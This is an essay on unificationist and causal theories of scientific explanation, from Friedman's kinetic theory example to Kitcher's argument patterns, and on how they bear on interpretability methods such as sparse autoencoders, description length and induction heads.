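# Unification and compression as standards for explaining what neural networks do

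## Explanation, description length and the parts of a network

Unificationism is the view in the philosophy of science that to explain is to account for many facts with few laws or few patterns of argument. The usual example is Newton, whose laws of motion and gravity yield both Galileo's rule for falling bodies and Kepler's rules for the planets, which had previously been unconnected. Given the relevant masses, distances and starting velocities, the same equations give the time a dropped stone takes to land and the orbit of Mars. Michael Friedman (in 1974) and Philip Kitcher (most fully in 1989) developed this idea into theories of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists Maxwell's unification of electricity and magnetism as another model case.

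On the rival causal view, to explain an outcome is to say what would have changed it. James Woodward's version links explanation to information that is useful for manipulation and control. An example from Wesley Salmon shows what the causal view adds. Mr Jones takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. It is true that men who take the pill do not become pregnant, but taking his pills away would change nothing. If Ms Jones stopped taking the pill, she might become pregnant. The pills are causally relevant to her outcome but not to his, although the same sort of generalisation covers them both. One of the main disputes between the two camps is whether unification can distinguish such cases without relying on the notion of a cause.

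The dispute has a counterpart in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Interpretability researchers often prefer the shorter of two descriptions of a network, and they hope to find the same parts in many networks. They also intervene on networks to see what makes a difference to the output. These two approaches can lead to different explanations of even a very small network.

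### A network of three units

Take a network with one number x as its input, three units in the middle, and one number y as its output:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
h₃ = max(0, x)
y = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first two units come from *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) and together compute the absolute value of x. The third unit does not contribute to that computation.

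The parameters of this network are its weights, which are 1, −1 and 1 into the units and 1, 1 and 0 out of them. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the values of h₁, h₂ and h₃, which depend on the input. They are (3, 0, 3) for x = 3 and (0, 2, 0) for x = −2. Language models have far more parameters and activations. Even the small model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes has 67 million parameters in four layers.

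Ablating a part means removing it or fixing its value and observing the effect on the output. Setting h₁ to zero changes the output from 3 to 0 for x = 3 but has no effect for x = −2, so h₁ is causally relevant only on the first input. Setting h₃ to zero never changes the output, even though h₃ always has the same activation as h₁. Someone who only recorded activations would therefore have no reason to treat the two units differently.

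A circuit is a subset of the network that replicates the network's behaviour. This is the sense used in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether such explanations are unique. In this example, the first two units and their weights form a circuit. If all inputs were positive, the first unit would be enough.

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the removed activation. Bushnaq and colleagues list zero, the unit's average value and a random value among the usual choices. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −4 and 4, so that h₁ averages 1. Replacing h₁ with that average at x = −2 raises the output from 2 to 3, so the unit appears relevant on an input where setting it to zero had no effect. A claim of causal relevance is therefore incomplete without the replacement value. Bushnaq and colleagues ablate parts of the parameters instead, so they don't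 need to choose a baseline for activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

In real networks a single unit often takes part in several unrelated computations, so a list of units makes a poor parts list. Researchers look instead for features, meaning properties that the network itself represents and uses, possibly spread over many units. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few ingredients. It has two halves:

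encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)
decoder: â = W_dec z + b_dec

Here a is a vector of activations from the network under study, and â is the attempt to rebuild it. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and zᵢ gives the amount of latent i that goes into the mixture. The dictionary usually has many more entries than a has numbers. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

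loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of active latents per input. But L0 is based on a count, which changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty sums the sizes of the zᵢ instead. Sparsity is itself a proxy for how well people can understand the latents. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) observe in *Interpretability as Compression* that this understanding is the real aim, but human ratings aren't differentiable, so gradient-based training can't optimize them directly.

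The three-unit network needs only two latents, d₁ = (0.71, 0, 0.71) and d₂ = (0, 1, 0), each of length one. Without some limit on length, training could lower the penalty by scaling up the dictionary and shrinking z. The activation (3, 0, 3) is 4.24 times d₁, and (0, 2, 0) is 2 times d₂. One active latent rebuilds any activation this network can produce. The penalty trades a little accuracy for sparsity, so for (3, 0, 3) the loss with this dictionary is lowest when the first latent has the value 4.24 − λ/2, which is slightly too small.

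This is an excellent result by the SAE's own standard, but half of d₁ points along the idle third unit. The loss depends only on the activations and not on their later effects, so no amount of training on it could separate the half of d₁ that matters from the half that doesn't. It is therefore useful to distinguish "latent" from "feature", because a latent is a product of the method and may not match anything the network uses.

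### Counting bits

Description length can be measured in bits. Under a suitable code, a message with probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so a message with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Because more probable messages get shorter codewords, a hypothesis that makes the data probable also provides a way to send the data in fewer bits.

The minimum description length principle (MDL), due to Jorma Rissanen, builds on this. In its simplest form, the two-part code, the sender first transmits a hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of H. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises the total:

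L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H)

An elaborate hypothesis makes the first part long and a bad fit makes the second part long.

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from a string of 10,000 binary digits that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. Sending it literally takes 10,000 bits. The sender could instead send a rule, in the form of a one-line program that prints 0001 in a loop. Grünwald's program has 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits a character. Given the rule, the string has probability 1, so the sender needs no more bits to specify it. If one digit at a random place were wrong, the sender could keep the rule and add the position of the exception, which would take about 13 more bits.

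The same string takes many more bits under a code that can express only the proportion of ones. In the version in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016), the sender first states how many of the n digits are ones, which takes log₂(n + 1) bits, and then sends the string in n·H(θ) bits. Here θ is the proportion of ones and H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ) is the entropy per digit. A quarter of the digits in the repeated string are ones, so the total is 13 + 8,113 = 8,126 bits. The string is perfectly regular, but this code cannot express a repeating block.

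Description length depends on the code used, and the choice of code can decide the result. For any two general programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. But that constant can matter when data are few, and no algorithm always finds the shortest program. Researchers therefore choose a narrower code. Grünwald regards the code for hypotheses as the weak point, because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Neural networks make this harder because their parameters must be rounded to some precision before they can be sent, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) notes that the choice of precision itself shifts the balance between the two parts.

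The link with Newton is fairly direct. Grünwald's tutorial also considers a table of heights and fall times, which one can shorten by sending the coefficients of the quadratic law, then the heights, then the small differences between the measured and predicted times. But unificationists count laws or patterns, so an enormous law still counts as one, whereas MDL measures its length in bits. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities in an explanation from its length in bits and from the length of the shortest program that generates it, and warn that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

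There is also an old worry that compression is too easy to count as explanation. In an earlier paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but does not obviously help anyone understand it. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. That seems right, but it does not specify which compressions those are.

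### Five things to compress

Part of the trouble is that "a short description of the network" can mean a description of any of at least five things. The three-unit network has a short description of each.

| What the explanation compresses | A short description for the three-unit network |
|---|---|
| Activations | One active latent per input, from a dictionary of two |
| Input-output behaviour | y is the absolute value of x |
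| Parameters | Weights 1, −1, 1 going in and 1, 1, 0 coming out |
| The computation | One unit passes positive inputs on, another flips the sign of negative ones, and the output is their sum |
| Facts about many networks | Networks trained on this task have one unit for each sign (if that is so) |

A short description of one of these need not be, or lead to, a short description of another. The activations compress into two latents, one of which is half idle. The behaviour can be described in a phrase, but the phrase is equally true of a machine that squares x and takes the square root. Parameters can change without changing the computation. For example, if the first unit's input weight is doubled and its output weight halved, the network computes y as before. A short generalisation may hold for a thousand networks and still leave most of what each one computes undescribed.

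Bushnaq and colleagues look for the fewest and simplest pieces of a network's parameters that matter on each input. They say that the length of this description is only a proxy for the length of a description of the computation, and that they know of no principled general measure of how simple a computation is. They also construct a case in which a short description gives a bad explanation. For each training input, they invent one component that reproduces the network's output on that input and declare it the only component that matters there. Each input then has a description one component long, but together the components form a lookup table that could be written without looking at the network's internals.

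An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it matches the network's outputs. It is mechanistically faithful if its steps also match the steps by which the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the stronger property explanatory faithfulness, and they require the explanation's intermediate values at each layer to closely match the network's activations over a stated range of inputs. A lookup table of the network's outputs on its training data is behaviourally faithful on that data but not mechanistically faithful at all. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such a table by requiring the output to be preserved when any combination of the supposedly unimportant components is switched off, fully or partly.

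Minimising description length does not by itself require an explanation to account for a network's components. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) measure an explanation with a two-part code, which combines the complexity of the explanation with the information needed to correct it. They point out that if the corrections concern only the network's final outputs, a short code guarantees only that the explanation is faithful to the network's behaviour. They therefore require the explanation to reconstruct what each component does as well.

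Sparsity can work against mechanistic faithfulness. Olah trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, on a network that computes the absolute value of each of several inputs separately. The transcoders normally recovered the right units, one for each sign of each input. Olah then made a single data point, with the value 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, make up 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned a latent for that one point. The network treats the point like any other, but the correct account of it needs three active latents while the false one needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the false account. Olah presents this as a preliminary note about a toy model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy network that computes Boolean functions. Transcoders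 that span several layers can rewrite the network's multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, which matches its behaviour but hides the order of the steps.

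## Counting laws: Michael Friedman and the kinetic theory of gases

Physicists mostly explain regularities, such as why water turns to steam when heated or why planets obey Kepler's laws, rather than single events. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) asked what it is about explanations of regularities that gives people understanding.

On Carl Hempel's account, the leading one at the time, to explain something is to derive it from laws. Friedman accepted derivation as a requirement but thought it was not enough for understanding. A falling barometer gives good grounds to expect a storm but doesn't show why the storm comes. Hempel and his co-author Paul Oppenheim had also admitted a difficulty with explaining laws this way, since the conjunction of two laws entails each of them but does not necessarily explain either. Another popular view was that explanations make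 strange things familiar, but physics often explains familiar things by stranger ones, as when it explains the refraction of light by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves. Friedman also wanted an objective standard, one that would not change with the tastes of scientists or of their period, and critics later used this requirement against his own theory.

### From three gas laws to one theory

Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a crowd of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. It accounts for three regularities that scientists could otherwise only accept as brute facts:

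- The Boyle-Charles law: for a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume is (approximately) proportional to temperature.
- Graham's law: light gases diffuse faster than heavy ones, at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of the molecular mass.
- The specific heat capacities of gases, meaning the energy it takes to warm a given amount by one degree.

Friedman does not go through the derivations, but the textbook versions are short. If N molecules of mass m bounce around in a volume V, their collisions with the walls produce a pressure P such that

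PV = ⅓ N m v²

where v² is the average of the squared speeds. Now add the assumption that temperature T measures the average energy of motion, so that ½mv² = (3/2)kT for some constant k. Substituting gives PV = NkT, the Boyle-Charles law. Two gases at the same temperature have the same ½mv², so typical speeds fall with the square root of the mass, which is the basis of Graham's law. The total energy of motion is (3/2)NkT, so one degree of warming takes (3/2)Nk. That last result is right for gases of single atoms, and other gases need more, because their molecules also rotate.

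Friedman argues that if the kinetic theory had yielded only the first gas law, it would have replaced one brute fact with another and added nothing to our understanding. It adds to our understanding because the same laws of mechanics also yield the other two gas laws, as well as Kepler's and Galileo's laws.

He therefore calls scientific understanding global. In his view, our total understanding grows when there are fewer independent facts to accept as given. This answers an old complaint that science only replaces one puzzle with another, since the basic facts that explain everything else remain unexplained. The usual reply is that a fact can explain others without having an explanation of its own. Friedman thought this was not quite enough, because it doesn't explain how anyone's total understanding has grown. On his account, the basic facts can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics,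 as long as there are few of them.

The reduction in the gas case is somewhat smaller than three to one, because we also have to accept the link between temperature and molecular energy, which is not a law of mechanics. Roche and Sober point out in *Explanation = unification* (2017) that if two laws each needed a separate link, replacing them with mechanics and two links would raise the count from two to three. All three gas laws can be derived using the same link, so the count still falls.

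### What counts as one law

All of this assumes that laws can be counted. Friedman starts from the set K of law-like sentences that scientists accept at a given time, together with all their law-like consequences. K is infinite, so its size can't show whether an explanation has reduced the number of laws. Counting logically independent sentences also fails, because anyone could join the three gas laws B, G and H into "B and G and H", call it a single law, and claim to have cut three brute facts to one. We can't reject this by saying that the conjunction is equivalent to three laws and so counts as three. Any law S with a consequence P is equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P then S", so the same reasoning would count every law as two laws, or as any larger number.

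Friedman's way out is to look at the grounds for accepting each sentence. He builds up the count in five steps:

1. A sentence S is *acceptable independently* of Q if there are sufficient grounds for accepting S that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting Q.
2. A *partition* of S is a set of sentences that are jointly equivalent to S, each of them acceptable independently of S.
3. S is *K-atomic* if it has no partition.
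4. The *K-cardinality* of a set of sentences is the size of the smallest set of K-atomic sentences equivalent to it.
5. S *reduces* a set Δ if adding S lowers the count, that is, if K-card(Δ ∪ {S}) < K-card(Δ).

Adding a sentence S to a set can lower the count because S may entail everything else in the set, in which case S alone can replace the whole set. On Friedman's first definition, one law explains another if the second is among the independently acceptable consequences of the first, and the first reduces the set of those consequences.

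Suppose that the kinetic theory, M, is K-atomic. The set {B, G, H} has a count of three. Adding M gives a set equivalent to {M}, which has a count of one, so M explains each of the gas laws. But adding the conjunction "B and G and H" leaves the count at three, so the conjunction explains nothing. It has a partition into three because measurements of pressure and volume are grounds for B without being grounds for the whole conjunction, and G and H likewise have their own grounds. The artificial pair "P" and "if P then S" does not normally partition a law S, because the only reason to believe "if P then S" may be a prior belief in S. Without the condition about grounds, either the conjunction would count as a reduction or no law would count as one law.

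### Laws that explain together

Philip Kitcher replied two years later in *Explanation, conjunction, and unification* (1976). His objection, as Roche and Sober set it out, is that only K-atomic sentences, which can't be partitioned, can explain anything on this account. If X can be partitioned into two parts, both parts are independently acceptable consequences of X and together are equivalent to X, so adding X to its consequences can't lower the count.

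This is a problem because good explanations often use several laws jointly. Kitcher's example is the law of adiabatic expansion, which describes how a gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat with its surroundings. Roughly, the first law of thermodynamics implies that the energy for the expansion must come from the gas, so the gas cools, and the Boyle-Charles law then fixes the pressure at the new temperature and volume. The two laws have separate evidence, so their conjunction is not atomic, and on Friedman's account it explains nothing. Friedman had already loosened his definition so that adding an irrelevant law to a good explanation would not spoil it. The looser definition does not help here, because neither law yields the adiabatic law by itself.

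Kitcher later counted patterns of argument instead of laws. Roche and Sober agree that his objection refutes Friedman's definition, but they think Friedman's basic idea survives. They replace ordinary entailment with "relevant entailment", which requires that for each occurrence of a non-logical term in the premises, some substitute would break the derivation. "If F then G, and F" relevantly entails G, but "F and G" does not relevantly entail F, because F would still follow whatever replaced G. A conjunction therefore never explains its own conjuncts, but it may explain other laws that follow from the conjuncts together.

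With this change, the two gas laws can explain adiabatic expansion, but only if they relevantly entail at least three independent laws, because the pair itself still counts as two. Roche and Sober assume that it does entail that many. If adiabatic expansion were the only thing that followed from the pair, then on the repaired account the pair would still not explain it, even though the derivation would be the same. A defender of Friedman could accept this as part of what "global" means, but the result is strange, because most physicists would call the derivation an explanation.

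Roche and Sober's test of relevant entailment also fails to detect causal irrelevance, because it tests only the argument. They mention the man who takes birth-control pills as a familiar case of a derivation with irrelevant information in it. But the derivation can use the premises "men who take the pill do not become pregnant" and "Mr Jones is a man who takes the pill". Changing "takes the pill" in either premise breaks the derivation, so the derivation needs every term, even though the pills have no effect on whether Mr Jones becomes pregnant.

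### The count depends on the evidence

Roche and Sober's own objection concerns independent acceptability, which Kitcher had left alone. They read "grounds" as evidence, and say that evidence E is sufficient for accepting S when the probability of S given E is above some threshold c. S is then acceptable independently of Q, for a given person at a given time, if that person has evidence E with

p(S | E) > c and p(Q | E) ≤ c

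Suppose a law L₃ entails two others, L₁ and L₂. One scientist has separate evidence for each of the three laws. A second scientist has evidence only for L₃, and accepts L₁ and L₂ because they follow from it. On Friedman's definition, L₃ explains L₁ for the first scientist but not for the second, although both accept the same laws and can give the same derivation. Roche and Sober object that what explains what should not depend on the evidence someone has. Causes produced effects long before anyone had evidence of them, and a derivation of one law from another does not normally mention the evidence for either. The objection is especially strong against Friedman because he had asked for objectivity himself.

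An obvious remedy is to consider all possible evidence instead of the evidence in hand, but this makes laws too easy to split into independently acceptable parts. S would be acceptable independently of Q if some possible evidence, under some assignment of probabilities, would make S acceptable without making Q acceptable. Roche and Sober prove that this condition fails only when S entails Q. "All F are G" is equivalent to "all F that are H are G" together with "all F that are not H are G". Neither half entails the whole, so each is acceptable independently of it. Any generalisation can be split this way, so under this criterion no generalisation is atomic and none explains anything.

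Real evidence is enough to split a law. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, divides Newton's law of gravitation into a law for pairs of astronomical bodies, a law for pairs with one astronomical and one smaller body, and a law for pairs of smaller bodies. The motions of the planets and the moon support the first, falling apples the second, and Henry Cavendish's torsion-balance experiment the third. Cavendish did that experiment in the 1790s, more than a century after Newton published the law. By Friedman's test, the law could be divided this way only after the experiment, so confirming the law stopped it from counting as a single law.

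Friedman replied to Salmon about this kind of case, in a passage Roche and Sober quote, that a generalisation whose parts have all passed direct tests just summarises what people already know. That is hard to believe about gravitation, though it may be right for "all the coins in this drawer are silver".

### Circuits and latents

Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they count the parts of a network. The three-unit network computes the absolute value of x, which means that y equals x when x is zero or more and that y equals −x when x is negative. Someone who has tried only positive inputs might accept the first claim and not the second. By Friedman's test these are two facts, and the network has one working unit for each. But the absolute value fact can also be split at x = 1, into a claim about inputs above 1 and a claim about all other inputs. Someone could likewise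 have evidence for one of these claims and not the other, yet no unit in the network corresponds to this split.

An invented example shows how much can turn on this. Suppose that a language model tends to write a capital letter after the end of a sentence, and also sometimes starts a new paragraph there. Two explanations predict its outputs equally well:

- Explanation A has one circuit that handles both tasks. The circuit reads three latents, which respond to full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
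- Explanation B has two circuits, one for each task. Both read a single latent for the end of a sentence.

The difference in latents could come from the size of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents may replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. This can make it unclear which explanation has fewer parts.

| Way of counting | Explanation A | Explanation B | Fewer parts |
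|---|---|---|---|
| Each circuit once, each latent once | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | B |
| Each circuit once, the split latent as one | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | A |
| Each circuit once per task, each latent once | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | B |
| Each circuit once per task, the split latent as one | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Neither |

Friedman's test would favour the third row for a team that had studied each task and each punctuation mark separately. It might favour another row for a team with less data on the same network. Measuring the explanations in bits would remove the need to decide what counts as one part, but the team would then have to choose a code.

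The explanation with fewer parts may also be wrong. Roche and Sober give the example of a rose and a fire hydrant that are both red, where the correct explanation cites two separate causes. Capital letters and new paragraphs might also have separate causes. Roche and Sober accept that a unifying hypothesis is often more probable before the facts are known, but they think this concerns what to believe and does not settle what explains what.

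Experiments on the network could narrow the choice. If ablating one group of weights stops the capital letters without affecting the paragraphs, and ablating another group does the opposite, that is a good reason to count two circuits. If the three punctuation latents have the same effect on everything later in the network, that is a good reason to count them as one. Counts made this way would depend more on the network than on what a team happens to have measured, which is closer to the objectivity Friedman wanted. But they use causal relevance to decide what the items are, so a unificationist could not then use the count to explain what causal relevance is.

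## Repeated patterns of argument: Philip Kitcher and the flagpole's shadow

In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) set out a theory that counts argument patterns. He presented it as a view that Hempel's school had sometimes suggested, and argued that it overcomes some of the worst problems of Hempel's official account. He gave the fullest version in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). His aim is still close to Friedman's. In a passage quoted by Mulnix (2011) in *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*, Kitcher says that using a few patterns many times reduces the number of types of facts that we must accept as brute.

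Kitcher's best case against measuring explanatory progress by counting laws comes from classical genetics, which explains how offspring inherit traits. Mendel's version had two general laws. Each parent passes on either of its two copies of a gene with probability ½, and different genes are inherited independently. Thomas Hunt Morgan's school then found that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, so geneticists replaced the second law with a blank, to be filled with a separate number for each pair of genes. Later they found cases in which one copy of a gene gets into more than half of the offspring, and the first law became a blank too. Hardly any law about all genes remained, yet geneticists could explain more crosses than before, using the same steps. They assigned genes to the parents, calculated the expected genes of the offspring, and worked out the traits from those.

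### Blanks, filling instructions and stringency

For Kitcher, an explanation is a derivation, meaning an argument in which each line is marked as a premise or as a consequence of earlier lines. An argument pattern consists of a sequence of schematic sentences, their filling instructions and a classification. Replacing some of the words in a derivation with letters turns its lines into what Kitcher calls schematic sentences. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, here the name of a gene variant for A and the name of a trait for P. The classification identifies which lines are premises and how the others follow.

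Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, gives a short version of one of Kitcher's examples, which explains why two groups of organisms share a trait:

1. G and G′ descend from a common ancestor G₀.
2. Members of G₀ had F.
3. F is heritable.
4. Nothing modified F between G₀ and G, or between G₀ and G′.
5. Therefore, members of G and G′ have F.

F stands for a trait and the other letters for groups of organisms. Lines 1 to 4 are premises, and line 5 follows from them. If F is hair and the two groups are lions and bats, the resulting argument explains why lions and bats both have hair.

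A pattern is more stringent if it is harder to find arguments that fit it. A pattern can have so few restrictions that any argument fits it, or so many that only one does. Kitcher has no general measure of stringency, but he compares patterns in two kinds of case. One pattern is more stringent than another of the same form if it can be filled in only some of the ways the other can. A pattern can also be more stringent because it spells out intermediate steps that the other leaves open.

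### A pattern for a language model

Interpretability researchers have a good candidate for such a pattern in the induction head, a part found in many language models that helps them continue repeated sequences. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a head "attends to" the positions it copies from. In a simplified form, the pattern is:

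1. In text T, token A stands at position j and at exactly one earlier position, i, where token B comes directly after it.
2. At every position, head P of model M adds a record of the token just before that position.
3. At every position, head Q of M attends to the earlier position whose record matches the current token, if there is exactly one.
4. Head Q adds most to the score of the token at the position it attends to.
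5. Therefore, at j, head Q attends to position i + 1 and adds most to the score of B.
6. At j, the token to which Q adds most has the highest total score.
7. Therefore, M's top prediction for the token after j is B.

The filling instructions require the name of a model for M, a text for T, tokens for A and B, and positions for i and j such that i + 1 comes before j. P and Q must be attention heads of M, with P in an earlier layer than Q. Line 5 follows from lines 1 to 4, line 7 follows from lines 5 and 6, and the other lines are premises.

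Suppose the text is "lamp river seven cloud lamp", with one token per word. Then A is "lamp", B is "river", i is 1 and j is 5. At position 5, head Q attends to position 2 and the model predicts "river". If we add "river" to the text, A becomes "river", B becomes "seven", and the model predicts "seven" by the same pattern. Repeated use of the pattern explains how the model completes the list.

In the text "Dr Okafor arrived late. The nurse greeted Dr", if each word and the full stop count as one token each, A is "Dr", B is "Okafor", i is 1 and j is 9. The pattern yields "Okafor". If the premises are true in both cases, continuing a random list and remembering a surname are two uses of the same pair of heads, though someone who saw only the outputs could easily treat them as unrelated abilities.

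We could loosen this pattern by letting P and Q stand for any parts of the model, or by deleting lines 2 to 4 and saying only that line 5 follows from line 1 and some facts about M. The looser patterns would also cover models that continue sequences in other ways. We could derive more conclusions from them, but we would learn less about each model.

### The explanatory store

Kitcher judges an explanation as part of a set of derivations. Let K be the statements that scientists accept at a given time. There are many ways to derive some members of K from others, and Kitcher calls a set of such derivations a systematisation of K. The explanatory store, E(K), is the systematisation that best unifies K, and a derivation is an acceptable explanation only if it belongs to E(K).

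Three quantities determine how well a systematisation unifies K:

- the number of patterns it uses (fewer is better)
- the stringency of those patterns (more is better)
- the number of different conclusions it yields (more is better)

Kitcher also forbids selective use of a pattern. Someone who accepts a derivation of Mars's path can't reject a derivation of Venus's path that follows the same pattern and has equally acceptable premises.

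Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh the number of patterns, their stringency and the number of conclusions against one another. If three patterns yield 100 conclusions and four equally stringent patterns yield the same 100, the set of three is better. But if the four patterns yield 130 conclusions, his theory doesn't rank the two sets. He hoped that some further set of patterns would always combine the advantages of both, but admitted that he didn't know whether it would, and allowed that some bodies of belief might have no single best systematisation. Minimum description length does specify how to make such trade-offs, but only relative to a code.

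Another question is how to count patterns that resemble each other. In a passage from 1981 that Roland quotes, Kitcher says a set of patterns unifies better if its members share a common core. For example, a pattern for a head that copies names might share lines 4 to 7 with the induction pattern, and it would seem too strict to count the two as entirely separate.

### The flagpole and its shadow

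Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 35 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow on flat ground is 10 / tan 35°, or about 14.3 metres long. Someone who knows the length of the shadow can also work out the height, since 14.3 × tan 35° is about 10. The shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, but on Hempel's account both derivations are explanations, because both are valid and use laws. Sylvain Bromberger raised this problem in the 1960s.

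A causal theorist can easily answer that a taller pole would have a longer shadow, whereas the shadow gets longer every evening without the pole changing. Kitcher wants the same result without assuming anything about causes. He starts from the way scientists normally explain a thing's size, by describing how it came into existence and what has happened to it since. With a flagpole, the designer chose a height, the builders followed the design, and nothing has bent or broken the pole. The history of a star or a mountain range is more complicated, but Kitcher thinks all these explanations share a pattern, which he calls origin-and-development.

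Suppose someone wants to explain heights by shadows. If they add a shadow pattern to the origin-and-development pattern, they have one more pattern but no new conclusions, because the old pattern already yields the heights. If they replace the old pattern, they lose conclusions, because an object in the dark has a size but no shadow. Both options unify worse than the system we have. We can keep the derivation of the shadow from the height, because it belongs to a pattern that covers shadows in general.

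Bas van Fraassen described a tower whose builder chose its height so that its shadow would reach a certain length. Kitcher replies that the builder's plan then explains the height. This is another origin-and-development explanation, in which the shadow matters only because the builder thought about it.

A harder objection is that even an object in the dark *would* cast a shadow of a certain length if light fell on it, and we could derive its size from that disposition. Kitcher tries to extend this idea to everything that has a size. Clear glass would cast a shadow if coated and lit, and the lining of an embryo's gut would cast one if unrolled and lit. A pattern that covers all these cases needs a term like "would cast a shadow if lit, or if coated and lit, or if unrolled and lit, or…". Kitcher rejects such terms as gerrymandered. He requires the terms in a pattern to be projectable, which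 means roughly that finding something true of some instances gives us reason to expect it of others. Without that rule, an opponent could join the shadow pattern and the origin-and-development pattern with an "or" and count them as one.

The argument therefore depends on which terms are projectable, and Kitcher takes this from the language scientists already use. Causal knowledge may have shaped that language. Perhaps the dispositions on the list seem unrelated because we know they involve different processes. If so, Kitcher has used some causal knowledge, though he would say that this knowledge came from earlier attempts at unification.

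The same kind of argument excludes irrelevant facts, which Roche and Sober's repair of Friedman's theory could not do. If a magician casts a spell on some salt and the salt then dissolves in water, we don't want to say that it dissolved because all "hexed" salt dissolves. Chemists already have a pattern that starts from the molecules of salt and water and covers both hexed and ordinary salt, so the hexing pattern adds nothing. Similarly, if Mr Jones takes the pill and does not become pregnant, a pattern that starts from male anatomy explains why and also covers men who don't take the pill.

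Kitcher's argument has to change if every case has the irrelevant property. All salt is "hexable", meaning that a magician could cast a spell on it, so "all hexable salt dissolves" covers just as many cases as "all salt dissolves". Kitcher adds a principle of simplification, which tells us to drop clauses that a derivation doesn't need. This seems reasonable, but it goes beyond the three quantities he started with.

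### Which "because" comes first

Kitcher claims that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". Most people would say the reverse, that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow because the height causes the shadow. On Kitcher's view, people first looked for ways to derive many facts using a few patterns of argument. They came to see the facts in the conclusions as dependent on the facts in the premises, and they described much of this dependence as cause and effect.

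Kitcher's claim is about how a community first got its causal beliefs. Children learn these beliefs, and a language full of causal words, from their community, so a child doesn't have to compare systems of argument before concluding that a ball broke a window. Kitcher also points out that mathematicians regard some proofs as more explanatory than others, although nothing in mathematics causes anything. A theory of explanation that starts from causes can't easily account for this.

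David Lewis objected that the real causes of things might be a miscellaneous collection, in which case the most unified system of beliefs might leave some of them out. Kitcher answered by denying that there are causal truths independent of our search for order. He defined correct explanations as those that would be in the explanatory store in the limit, if science continued to develop rationally forever.

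This is a serious drawback, and it seems especially serious for neural networks. A model could continue random lists with an induction head but complete surnames with unrelated machinery. A researcher who wanted a unified theory might apply the induction pattern to both. Kitcher's reply to this sort of worry, which Roland quotes from a 1995 paper, is that scientists would recognise that no single pattern has true instances in every case, and so would use several. In this example, line 4 or line 6 would be false for surnames. But the reply assumes that someone can find out that the line is false, and Roland doubts that Kitcher's theory entitles him to assume this. Roland's argument uses a pattern that would fit anything.

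### Planetary motion in reverse

Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that unification can't account for the direction of explanation. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is a closed system that obeys Newtonian mechanics, such as the solar system without outside influences. Given the planets' masses, positions and velocities today, we can derive their positions in 2100. But Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so we can also derive today's positions from the masses, positions and velocities in 2100.

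Every prediction has a matching retrodiction that uses the same laws and the same kinds of premises. The two patterns are equally stringent and yield equally many conclusions. Kitcher's argument about the flagpole doesn't help here, because someone who dropped the predictive pattern and kept only the retrodictive one would lose nothing. Yet we normally think that the planets' current positions explain their positions in 2100, not the reverse. Barnes calls this a fatal deficiency in Kitcher's theory.

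According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, Barnes describes the retrodictions as evidence that something is true, not as explanations of why it is true. An astronomer could use them this way to date an ancient eclipse. This is a problem for Kitcher because unifying power alone doesn't distinguish arguments that give evidence from arguments that explain.

One reply is to accept the result and say that fundamental physics has no direction of explanation. That may be right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Kitcher can't give this reply, because he claimed that unification yields our ordinary judgments about cause and effect.

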